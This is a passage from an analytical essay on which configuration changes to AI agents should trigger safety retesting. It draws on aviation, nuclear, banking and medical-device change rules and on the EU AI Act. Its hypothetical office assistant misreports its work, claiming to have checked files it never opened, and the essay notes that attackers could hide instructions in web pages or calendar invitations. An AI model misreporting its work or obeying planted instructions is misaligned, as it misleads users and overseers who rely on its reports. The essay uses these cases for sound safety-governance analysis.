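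The JATR, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had approved the 737 MAX. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed aircraft, which worked for discrete changes but dealt poorly with cumulative effects, interactions between systems and pilots' responses. This finding complicates simply copying the aviation rule. Boeing had not updated some certification documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737.

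Boeing made the 2016 increase while the MAX was still awaiting FAA certification, which came in March 2017. A rule about changes to approved designs does not by itself require anyone to revisit an assessment made earlier in the same application. Product teams may likewise still be editing an AI model's system prompt between testing and launch. A retest trigger that applies only after release would miss those edits, so the trigger has to cover every difference from the tested configuration, whenever it arose.

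The MAX also illustrates a drawback of examining everything. The Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, 24 of them engineers. The FAA first delegated about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing and later delegated more, including safety documents related to MCAS. JATR members believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. A regulator who had to review every update to every AI agent would face the same pressure to hand the work back to the companies.

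### Sixty thousand configurations

Consider an agent with ten optional tools, four reasoning levels, three context lengths and a choice of five agent frameworks. Each tool can be on or off, so the tools alone allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The other settings allow 4 × 3 × 5 = 60, and the product is

1,024 × 60 = 61,440 configurations.

This count is modest and leaves out the system prompt, memory and sampling settings. Gringras made 62,808 model calls for his main experiment, enough to test each of these configurations about once with a single model. He used them to test 24 combinations of model and setup, with 2,617 calls each. Testing all 61,440 configurations as thoroughly would take about 161 million calls. Even his design could reliably detect only a fairly large change within one benchmark, a drop of 4.4 points from a 90% safe rate.

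A rule to retest after every change doesn't specify which configurations to test. Adding an optional eleventh tool, for example, creates another 61,440 possible configurations. A company could skip the ones nobody uses, and since most users stay near the defaults, the number of retests would depend on how many changes it makes. But testing only the popular configurations could miss a problem like the Claude Code bug of March 2026, which appeared only in idle sessions.

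A better reply is that neither of the two industries tests every change in full. OSHA suggests that a checklist and an authorized reviewer may be enough when a change's effect is minor and well understood, and that a complex change may need a formal hazard evaluation. Members of the JATR recommended evaluating every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, because any change could interact with other parts, but in proportion to the change's impact. On this reading, "every change" means that somebody records and reviews each one, and only a few lead to full testing.

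The reply answers the arithmetic objection but makes the view somewhat less appealing. If some changes get only a checklist, somebody has to judge in advance which ones are minor, and the argument from interactions was that nobody can. Running a few tests after every change would avoid most of that judgment.

### What a short test set can cover

The simplest short set starts from one baseline configuration and changes one setting at a time. In the example, that means ten tools, three other reasoning levels, two other context lengths and four other frameworks, or 19 variations plus the baseline. These 20 configurations show what each setting does on its own, but they would miss trouble that arises only when the browser and the long context are combined.

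With the same number of configurations, testers can cover every pair of settings, an approach called pairwise testing. They need at least 20 configurations because the four reasoning levels and five frameworks form 20 pairs. Testers can give each of these pairs its own configuration, then vary the context lengths and tools so that every remaining pair also appears at least once. The browser and the long context then appear together in at least one configuration, and usually in several.

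Adding an eleventh tool takes fewer configurations. Five with the new tool on, one per framework, are enough to combine it with every other setting at least once. Running the same five with the tool off gives a comparison, much as Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the bare model as a reference. At 1,000 runs per configuration, the ten configurations require 10,000 runs. Claude Code goes through about one version number a day, so a developer working at that pace would need roughly 10,000 runs a day if it tested each version as one change. A leading laboratory could probably afford this. A business that maintains its own customer-service agent probably couldn't, although it would also change the agent less often.

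Including a pair in the test set doesn't give a precise estimate of its misbehavior rate. Suppose testers spread 1,000 runs evenly over the 20 configurations, 50 runs in each. If one combination raises the misbehavior rate to 9%, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in its 50 runs is below 1%. If it raises the rate from 1% to 2%, those 50 runs will show no misbehavior more than a third of the time. Even one bad run would be weak evidence of an increase, because a steady 1% rate would produce about ten across the whole set. Testers can therefore use a short set to catch combinations that raise the rate a lot, but not to confirm that a low rate has stayed low.

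Pairwise testing can also miss misbehavior that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. Covering every triple in the example would take at least 60 configurations, because the reasoning levels, context lengths and frameworks alone form 60 combinations. Nobody has established how often misbehavior depends on pairs, triples or larger combinations, and pairwise testing makes sense only if most of it comes from small ones. Testers will also learn very little from covering every pair of settings if they run the new browser only on tasks that give the agent no reason to misuse it.

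## The view that each change should be screened against the safety argument

A developer that releases a model has reasons for judging its risk acceptable, and most later changes do not affect those reasons. If one reason is that an assistant cannot leak files because it has no network access, giving it a browser undermines that reason, but translating its menus into French does not. On this view, a change of any kind is material if it undermines part of the safety argument.

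Suppose each claim in the safety argument depends on certain configuration settings. When somebody proposes a change, a reviewer looks for claims that depend on a setting the change would alter. If there are none, the change goes ahead. Otherwise the reviewer asks whether each affected claim would still hold after the change, and the developer retests if any would not or if nobody can tell.

Screening each change against the safety argument takes much less work than retesting after every change, and unlike a rule that requires retesting only when the weights change, it covers new tools and permissions. But it needs a written safety argument specific enough that a change could contradict it.

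### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The part of the Code that covers these models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes closer to the screening view than the company policies and American statutes do. Each company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market.

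Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In effect, the provider writes some of its own retest triggers. For example, if the justification relied on a person approving every purchase an agent makes, the provider would have to list the removal of that approval as one of those conditions.

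Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include a condition listed under Measure 7.2 coming true, a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and evidence that the earlier evaluations were less valid than they seemed.

The most relevant example for configuration drift is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. Propensities are its tendencies to behave in certain ways, and affordances are what its setup allows it to do, given its tools, its computing power and how closely people oversee it. Under the Code, such a change can come from further training, access to additional tools or an increase in inference compute, the computing power spent on running a trained model. Additional tools and more inference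 compute, which a larger reasoning budget uses, leave the weights unchanged. The Code's glossary also counts versions with access to different tools as different versions of a model, so a provider cannot easily argue that the model is still the same one.

If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. If it discovers the change later, it has a "reasonable" time to do both. A full assessment means identifying the risks again, analyzing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of the evaluations involved, though the provider can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Without that reuse, a product that ships a new version nearly every day could not add tools at close to its current pace.

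Under Measure 1.2, providers run lighter tests between full assessments, at trigger points based on factors such as time, inference compute, user access or affordances. These tests can be automated. Each provider chooses its trigger points and has to justify them in its safety framework. A company could, for instance, run a short set of automated tests whenever it adds a tool or doubles the maximum reasoning budget. If the results are worrying, it has to investigate further, up to a full assessment.

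A provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for each model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out. To count as similarly safe or safer, the model must present no materially different risk scenario and must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Those benchmarks measure only capabilities, so a version that was more deceptive but no more capable would pass them. It would fail the remaining conditions only if the provider already knew or had reason to suspect that the risk had grown.

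The Code deals with systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model, rather than with keeping misbehavior rates up to date. An agent falsifying an expense report might be a sign of one of these risks, but the Code does not require anyone to track how often it happens. Providers must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. A provider could therefore write a safety argument that does not depend on any misbehavior rate, and that argument would still hold if a rate tripled.

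The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, began on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Outsiders have little way of seeing how companies apply Measure 7.6, because the full reports go to the AI Office and companies must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

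### The American rule for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a similar approach for power reactors for more than half a century. Each plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and contains the analyses showing that the plant could cope with various accidents. Section 50.59, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, allows a plant's owner to change what the report describes without asking the NRC, as long as the change does not require new technical specifications (operating limits written into the license) and does not meet any of eight criteria.

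The owner first screens the proposal. Something counts as a change only if it affects a function that the plant's design relies on, how operators perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. If the proposal does any of these, the owner writes an evaluation against the eight criteria. The owner needs the NRC's approval in advance if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report has analyzed
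- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make possible a different type of accident from any analyzed
- make possible a malfunction with a different result from any analyzed
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
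- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analyses.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, set numerical limits for a "minimal" increase. Most evaluations rely on engineering judgment, but where an owner calculates the change, NEI's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000) allow the frequency of an accident to rise by up to 10%, or by more if it stays below one in a million per year. The likelihood that a piece of equipment malfunctions may rise by up to a factor of two. The limit for equipment can be looser because one component usually contributes only a little to the risk of an accident. NEI warns that doubling the failure rate of a whole system, such as emergency power, would probably raise the frequency of a blackout at the plant by more than 10%, so the owner would need approval anyway. These figures come from the final draft of February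 2000, and the NRC endorsed the guideline that November in its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000).

NEI measures an increase in an accident's consequences against the remaining safety margin. In one of its examples, a fuel-handling accident would give someone at the plant's boundary a thyroid dose of 50 rem, a unit of radiation dose, and the regulatory limit is 300 rem. A tenth of the difference is 25 rem, so a change that raises the dose to 70 rem can go ahead, because the increase is only 20 rem and the total is below the NRC's separate guideline of 75 rem for this accident. If a change raises the dose from 25 rem to 65 rem, the owner has to ask the NRC first, because the increase of 40 rem is more than a tenth of the margin. The final dose is lower in the second case, but the change uses up more of the margin on which the plant's license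 was based.

The 10% limit on accident frequency has no such built-in protection. The owner compares each change with the report as amended by earlier changes, so ten successive 10% increases would multiply the frequency by about 2.6.

The NEI guidance also treats an increase as negligible if it is so small or uncertain that nobody can reasonably conclude the frequency has changed. Engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, so the lack of a visible trend is some evidence that the failure rate hasn't changed. The same rule would be much more permissive for an AI agent whose misbehavior nobody had measured in its new configuration.

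The 1999 revision of the rule introduced the "minimal" standard. According to NEI, owners had been filing requests for many changes that barely mattered, and had dropped some beneficial changes to avoid the process. The industry had an interest in saying so, but the NRC agreed to loosen the rule. The NRC has since gone further with guidance, effective June 11, 2026, that accepts another industry method as an alternative to the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

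### San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its two San Onofre reactors in January 2010 and January 2011. A steam generator transfers heat from radioactive reactor water to clean water through thousands of thin tubes. The company evaluated the replacements under section 50.59 and concluded that only some related changes to the technical specifications needed the NRC's approval. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation for the first reactor and found nothing wrong.

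On January 31, 2012, a tube in the second reactor's new generators leaked, and the operators shut the reactor down. The company estimated that the leak exposed the public to a dose of 0.00005 millirem, compared with a limit of 100 millirem per year. But inspectors then found that more than 100 tubes had worn from rubbing against one another. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), written by three senior NRC officials, attributes the wear to a design error. Conditions inside the generators were more severe than the designers had expected, which let the tubes vibrate. In June 2013, the company decided to close both reactors permanently.

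The NRC's staff did not consider this a failure of section 50.59. Dapas and colleagues argue that the rule was never meant to verify designs. Nobody had recognized the flaw, so the evaluation did not cover it, and the actual violation was the company's failure to check the design properly beforehand. The NRC rejected a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, which argued that the company should have sought approval. Dean's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* held that the company had correctly concluded that it did not need a license amendment for the new generators.

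The NRC's Office of the Inspector General was more critical. Its 2014 report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process*, looked partly at whether a full license review could have caught the problem. A former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told investigators that the company should have applied for a license amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. That official was speaking in hindsight, and the NRC's staff were defending their own rule, so it is hard to be sure what a full review would have found.

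The staff's defense is more troubling for the screening view than the official's criticism. If the staff are right, the company reached the correct conclusion under the rule and still installed faulty generators. This is tolerable at a nuclear plant because a separate law requires engineers to verify the design before the screening starts. AI developers have no equivalent requirement, and testing is their main way to verify a change. If screening determines whether they test a change, they have to screen it before they have verified it.

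A reviewer also works from a description of the change, which may not match what the company ships. For example, a reviewer could reasonably have approved the change that caused Claude Code's idle-session bug, because the fault was in the code, not the plan.

### Numerical thresholds for bank models

European banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and the results determine how much capital they must hold. A bank can save money by changing a model so that its loans look safer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) therefore sorts changes into three classes. Material changes need the supervisor's permission. The bank must report some others at least two months in advance, which gives the supervisor time to object, and it can report the rest afterwards.

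The regulation lists kinds of change and sets numerical thresholds. The thresholds apply only to decreases in risk-weighted exposure, the value of a bank's loans adjusted for their riskiness. A credit model change is material if it reduces this figure by 15% or more for the loans the model covers, or by 1.5% or more for the bank's credit risk overall. A drop of 5% or more for the loans covered requires advance notice. If a model covers €10 billion of a bank's €400 billion in risk-weighted exposure and a new version brings the €10 billion down to €8.4 billion, the change is material because of the 16% drop, even though the bank's total falls by only 0.4%. A separate regulation covers changes to market-risk models and has applied since November 3, 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311*, 2025).

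The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, now wants to rely more on numerical thresholds. Under the draft in its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), changes to how a bank validates a model or improves its data would no longer be material automatically, and would need only advance notice unless they breached a threshold. Complete redesigns, fundamental changes in how a model quantifies risk and certain changes to the definition of default would stay material whatever their numerical effect. The EBA says the large number of material changes had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to the models. It sent the draft to the Commission in March 2026, and the new rules cannot take effect until the Commission endorses them.

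Nuclear and banking regulators thus both found that they had been requiring approval for too many changes. But a bank can run the old and new versions of a model on the same loans and calculate the difference before it asks for permission. An AI developer can run two configurations on the same situations, but that is already a retest, and the result will vary between sets of runs. A numerical threshold is more useful later, for deciding whether the result of a light test under Measure 1.2 is bad enough to call for a full assessment.

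### An assistant gains a browser and an email account

A hypothetical office assistant can read and edit documents in the user's folders. It misbehaved in 30 of 3,000 test runs without web access, or 1%. Each time, it misreported its own work, for instance by claiming to have checked figures in a file it never opened. An automated grader that the developer had validated on document tasks counted these cases.

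The developer's safety argument has five parts:

- The misbehavior rate is 1%, and the developer will keep it below 2%.
- The user sees everything before it leaves the company.
- The version history can undo any edit.
- A filter blocks harmful requests from users.
- The assistant reads only text that the user's own company has written.

The product team now wants to add a browser and let the assistant send email without asking. The change affects most of the safety argument, so it cannot be screened out at the first step. The table applies questions modeled on the eight criteria in section 50.59.

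| Question | Answer | How the reviewer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Will the assistant misreport its work more often? | Unknown | Needs test runs |
| Are the safeguards more likely to fail? | Yes for the user's check, which no longer covers email. Unknown for the filter | Partly reasoning, partly test runs |
| Will misreporting do more harm? | Yes, a false claim can now go straight to a client | Reasoning |
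| Will a failed safeguard do more harm? | Yes, the version history cannot recall an email | Reasoning |
| Is a new type of misbehavior possible? | Yes, such as sending a private file to the wrong person | Reasoning |
| Can a safeguard fail in a new way? | Yes, the filter does not check instructions that an attacker hides in a web page | Reasoning |
| Will the misbehavior rate exceed the 2% limit? | Unknown | Needs test runs |
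| Does the method of measurement change? | Yes, the developer has not validated the grader on web sessions or email | Reasoning |

A single yes requires a retest, so the reviewer can decide without running the model. The answers also show what to test. Rerunning the original 3,000 document tasks would be a poor retest because few of them would give the assistant a reason to open a web page or write to a stranger. The testers need email tasks, web pages with planted instructions, and a grader that works on both. If the developer had signed the Code of Practice and the assistant's model fell within its scope, Measure 7.6 would probably also lead to a retest, and the developer would have to finish the work before release.

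Screening helps much less with a different change. Suppose the team leaves the tools alone and adds one sentence to the system prompt, telling the assistant to finish tasks without asking unnecessary questions. This creates no new type of misbehavior, makes no mistake more serious and does not affect the grader. The decision depends entirely on whether the assistant will misreport its work more often, which the reviewer can only guess. The worry is reasonable, since one of the factors Järviniemi and colleagues tested was an instruction to act independently. But under NEI's approach to uncertainty, the change would pass because nobody could point to a clear increase.

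NEI's limits would not help much either. If the misbehavior rate is 1%, the 10% limit for accidents would require detecting a rise to 1.1%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise takes more than 150,000 runs of each configuration. The limit for malfunctions is easier to check, but it would allow the rate to double.

Treating "unknown" as yes would fix this, but it would require a retest after every change to the system prompt, because nobody can rule out an effect on the rate by reading the new text. As a compromise, a developer could run the light tests in Measure 1.2 whenever the reviewer's answer is "unknown" and do a full retest only if those tests show a large increase.

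### Who does the screening, and against which argument

The party that does the screening usually wants to make the change. Southern California Edison evaluated its own steam generators at San Onofre, and the FAA did not examine MCAS closely because Boeing had assured it early on that the system would rarely activate. The nuclear rule guards against this somewhat by requiring owners to write down why a change does not need approval and to keep records of changes to the plant until its license ends. At least every 24 months, owners must also send the NRC summaries of their evaluations, and inspectors check a sample. The inspections help, but the inspector general concluded that inspectors had missed a chance in 2009 to notice the design changes at San Onofre.

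The Code of Practice relies more heavily on the provider, which decides whether a change is material and whether it undermines the provider's own justification. Providers must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the Code, unlike the nuclear rule, doesn't require a written evaluation of every change made without approval, so a wrong decision not to update a report could leave little record. Requiring providers to record each decision not to update a report, along with the claims the reviewer considered, would take them little effort and would give the AI Office something to inspect.

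Even an honest reviewer can compare a change only with the safety argument as written. At San Onofre, earlier inspections had found that the safety analysis report did not reflect many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years. The plant submitted six updates to the report over ten years, and NRC staff documented reviews of only two. Dapas and colleagues also recount the inspector general's finding that at least 14 methods of evaluation had changed with the new generators and that the company's screening mentioned none of these changes.

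For screening changes, a vague safety argument is worse than an outdated one. "Extensive testing found no serious concerns" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check a new browser tool against, while "the user sees everything before it leaves the company" rules out letting the model send email unsupervised. Companies that make specific claims will therefore have to retest more often, which gives them a reason to be vague. Measure 7.2 works against this by requiring providers to list the conditions under which their justification would fail. Its value will depend on whether the AI Office rejects reports that list no conditions or only unlikely ones.

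Being more specific does not solve the problem for claims about rates. A reviewer can check the one or two settings behind the claim that an assistant has no network access, but the claim that it misbehaves in 1% of runs may depend on every setting, because nobody knows which ones affect the rate. Strictly applied, the first step of the screening would therefore flag almost any change. To let some changes through, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the safety argument about which settings matter.

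Developers can reduce this problem by relying less on misbehavior rates. They can require a person to approve each outgoing message, limit the agent to reversible actions, or keep it off the network, and reviewers can check these limits whenever the configuration changes. But customers often buy an agent so that it can act without those limits. Once the office assistant can send email unsupervised, the developer has to rely more on evidence that it rarely sends the wrong thing.

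## The view that kinds of change should be approved in advance

A developer could get a whole kind of change approved before release, so that a reviewer doesn't have to start again with every new tool. The developer would write down which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result would make it drop the change. Once a regulator or customer accepts the plan, the developer can make any change within it without asking again. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its test goes back to the ordinary process.

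A change covered by the plan needs only the shorter test that the developer promised, not a full retest. Under a looser version of the view, very small changes, such as swapping one calendar tool for a nearly identical one, would not need even that test.

### Medical software before 2022

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. The rule is stricter for the highest-risk devices, where almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs the FDA's approval.

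In 2017 the FDA published guidance on applying this rule to software. A maker does not have to submit a change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the software to its cleared specification. For other changes, the maker asks whether the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, whether it requires a new safeguard, and whether it could significantly affect clinical performance. This screening resembles the first step of the American nuclear rule.

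Screening suited software that rarely changed. But makers of machine-learning devices retrain them on new data to improve clinical performance, so a successful update was likely to need a new submission.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested approving kinds of change in advance, and in December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a device maker does not need to file a new submission for a change that follows a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorized. The FDA can attach conditions to a plan, including performance requirements and a duty to notify people if the device does not work as intended.

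### The three parts of the FDA's plan

The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. According to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the current version also explains when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but a maker has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorized it. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts.

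The first is the description of modifications, in which the maker lists a limited number of specific, testable changes. It states whether software or people will carry out each update, whether every copy of the device will get the same update, and how often updates will come. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from a new make of scanner, and extending the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use.

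The second part, the modification protocol, covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The maker sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. If an update fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. The maker may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

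The third part is the impact assessment. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. This answers part of the argument from interactions, because the maker has to think about combinations before making any of the changes, which is possible only because the list is short.

The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to produce fewer false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the monitor catches, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model meets both conditions, the maker updates the labeling, tells users and releases it. In a second scenario, retraining unexpectedly lets the model predict instability before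 it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this apparent improvement, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

If the maker compares each version only with the last, small losses can add up. Suppose the monitor starts with 95% sensitivity and each test allows a loss of up to two points. Five updates could each pass and still bring sensitivity down to 85%. If the maker compares each version with the original, any version below 93% fails. The FDA wants tests against both the original and the latest version. The American nuclear rule, by contrast, lets small increases in risk accumulate.

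Departing from an authorized plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded," and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

One authorized example is GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines tumors and healthy organs on scans before radiation treatment. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026), a blog post from August, describes the clearance as one of the first major uses of such a plan in radiation oncology. The company can update the models without a new 510(k) each time. The drawback, according to the post, is that hospitals now depend on the company's own testing to catch a bad update.

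### Drug manufacturing under ICH Q12

Drug regulators have a similar arrangement for manufacturing changes. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on technical guidelines, adopted guideline Q12 in 2019. Two of the guideline's tools are relevant to AI configurations.

Established conditions are the details of a product and its manufacture that are necessary to assure quality. They are legally binding. A company needs the regulator's approval before making riskier changes to them, but only has to notify the regulator of other changes to them. It can change details that aren't established conditions under its own quality system. A company that understands its process well can justify a shorter list of established conditions. If experiments show that a tablet's quality depends on the drying temperature but hardly at all on the mixing speed,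 the company can propose leaving the mixing speed off the list.

The second tool is a protocol that the regulator approves before a change, such as a move to a new factory. In it, the company describes the change, the studies it will run and the results it must obtain. If the results meet these criteria, the company reports them under the procedure agreed in the protocol, which is often less demanding than the usual one. Otherwise, it has to apply in the normal way. The regulator therefore still sees the results of each change, whereas a device maker with an FDA plan mostly keeps them in its own files.

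An AI developer could also draw up a list of established conditions. The list might begin with nearly everything: the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, the context window, the reasoning budget and the agent framework. The developer could remove a setting after showing it has little effect on misbehavior. This would give companies a commercial reason to run the experiments Lee and colleagues called for, which vary one part of a framework at a time. Because settings interact, the developer would have to test each one in several configurations before removing it.

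### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains a form of advance approval, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people by their faces. Before being sold, these systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. In most fields the provider does the assessment itself.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and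 described them in the technical documentation.

The Act treats a planned change much as the FDA does, and *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) compares the two approaches. But Article 43(4) does not require a provider to write a protocol as detailed as the FDA's. A general-purpose office assistant would usually fall outside these rules, although the model underneath it might fall under the Code of Practice.

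It is unsettled whether drift within known bounds counts as foreseen. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes from one session to the next, and its provider documented that the notes would grow and that the agent's agreement with human recruiters would stay between 88% and 92%. Over six months, agreement falls from 91% to 89%. On a permissive reading, the provider foresaw this because agreement stayed within the documented range. On a stricter reading, the provider foresaw the range of results but not whatever changed in the agent's judgment, since an agent that had begun to favor younger applicants could have produced the same figures. It is also unsettled whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" when only its memory changes.

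Nannini and colleagues say that distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification is an unsolved compliance problem for agents. They also hold that drift in a high-risk agent must be traceable, so a documented range alone would probably not satisfy them. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that retraining, recalibration and software updates can stay within what the provider originally assessed, but they worry that users who have learned when to trust the old version may not notice that the new one behaves differently. They propose telling users about a permitted change only if it passes a set threshold.

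*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter test. An updated system is the same system only if it has the same function, the same requirements and the same level of success in meeting them. In one of the paper's cases, a hospital triage system's provider retrains it nightly during an outbreak and adds new fairness constraints. Accuracy is stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. The test supports the clinicians' position unless the provider committed to these changes beforehand. Ferrario offers the test as a tool for auditors and does not claim that the Act already requires it.

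Ferrario also finds that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two versions in use at the same time count as one system. This matters for AI agents because customers run the same model in many configurations at once, and someone has to decide whether a test of one configuration is evidence about the others.

### Acceptance contracts for business agents

The closest proposal for AI agents is *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026), by Liu, Liu and colleagues from PwC China and Tsinghua University. They suggest that a company write a versioned contract for each agent it deploys. The contract contains mandatory tests, rules the agent may never break, minimum quality levels, the users the agent may serve and limits on its resources. When the company changes the model, a tool or the group of users, it sorts the requirements into four groups: keep, convert, add or retire.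 It then tests the changed agent against the contract.

Two of their rules would be useful in any plan. The first is that the company fixes the acceptance conditions before anyone starts improving the changed agent. If the conditions have to change, it issues a new version of the contract and reports this separately. The second is that a test can be recorded as pass, fail, unknown or not run, and only a pass counts, so a company can't treat a broken test as reassurance. In one of their trials, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts, which a careless summary could easily have hidden.

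Liu and colleagues say they have not yet shown that contracts improve results. They do report an experiment with a related system, GUARD, which edits the framework around a fixed model and accepts an edit only after weighing its gains against its new failures. Across 236 test tasks, the original framework scored 65.8%, GUARD scored 66.5%, and adopting the best-looking edit without that check scored 56.1%. So the check prevented a large loss but produced almost no gain. These scores measure success at tasks, and the contracts are also mainly about whether the agent's work is acceptable, though a company could add a limit on misbehavior to the rules.

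### A sample plan for adding tools

Consider again the hypothetical office assistant that edits documents. Before anyone gave it a browser or email, it misbehaved in 1% of test runs, and its developer promised to keep the rate below 2%. The developer expects customers to ask for access to more of their own records. A short plan might look like this:

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Up to five new tools that only read records in the customer's own systems, such as an inventory database |
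| Changes excluded | Tools that write, send, spend or run code; sources that outsiders can write to; new weights |
| Test set | 3,000 runs on new tasks that call for the new tool, and 3,000 on the original kind of document task, with all tools added so far switched on |
| Stopping limit | 46 or more misbehaving runs in either set, or any run in which the assistant alters a record through the tool |
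| After a failure | The developer records the result and does not release the tool. It repeats the test only if the cause lay elsewhere, such as a server outage |
| Release | 5% of customers for two weeks, then everyone, with a notice to users |
| Rollback | The developer can switch the tool off within an hour, and deletes whatever the assistant saved to memory from it |
| Expiry | A full retest after five tools, twelve months or new weights, whichever comes first |

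The exclusion of sources that outsiders can write to rules out even a read-only calendar tool, because anyone can send an invitation and an attacker could hide instructions in one. If the tool were added, the developer could no longer claim that the assistant reads only text from the user's own company.

If a new tool leaves the misbehavior rate at 1%, testers should see about 30 bad runs in each set, and the chance of reaching the limit of 46 in a set is below 1%. If the tool raises the rate to 2%, the chance of staying under the limit is about 3%. A tool that raises the rate less, say to 1.4%, would usually pass. But because the testers leave earlier tools on and use the same limit for every new tool, they should catch small increases that add up to a large one.

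The rule against repeating a failed test keeps the chance of passing a tool that doubles the misbehavior rate at 3%. If a developer could run the test ten times and keep the best result, that chance would rise to about one in four.

Software is easier to roll back than a drug, but a rollback doesn't undo everything. Switching off a tool does not remove what the assistant has already written into its memory, so the plan includes deleting it. Switching off a tool also would not recall an email the assistant had sent, so it makes sense to begin with read-only tools.

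### Where the medical comparison breaks down

The FDA's plan removes the slow, expensive submission but keeps the testing. Most AI developers need nobody's permission to add a tool, so testing is their main expense, and the sample plan still takes 6,000 runs per tool. They do benefit from choosing the limit before they see the result, because a developer who has committed to stopping at 46 bad runs can't easily decide afterwards that 60 is acceptable. The commitment works only if someone outside the company knows the limit and can object. A provider that has signed the Code of Practice could include such a plan in the safety framework it already has to justify.

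A looser plan that approved a class of tools without testing each one would save far more testing, if similar tools turn out to affect behavior in similar ways.

Another difficulty is that a general-purpose model lacks the defined intended use of a medical device. Tests for a program that outlines tumors can cover the scans it is likely to process, but adding a tool to a general-purpose model often changes what people use it for. International guidance on these plans, summarized in Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), likewise assumes that the intended use will stay the same.

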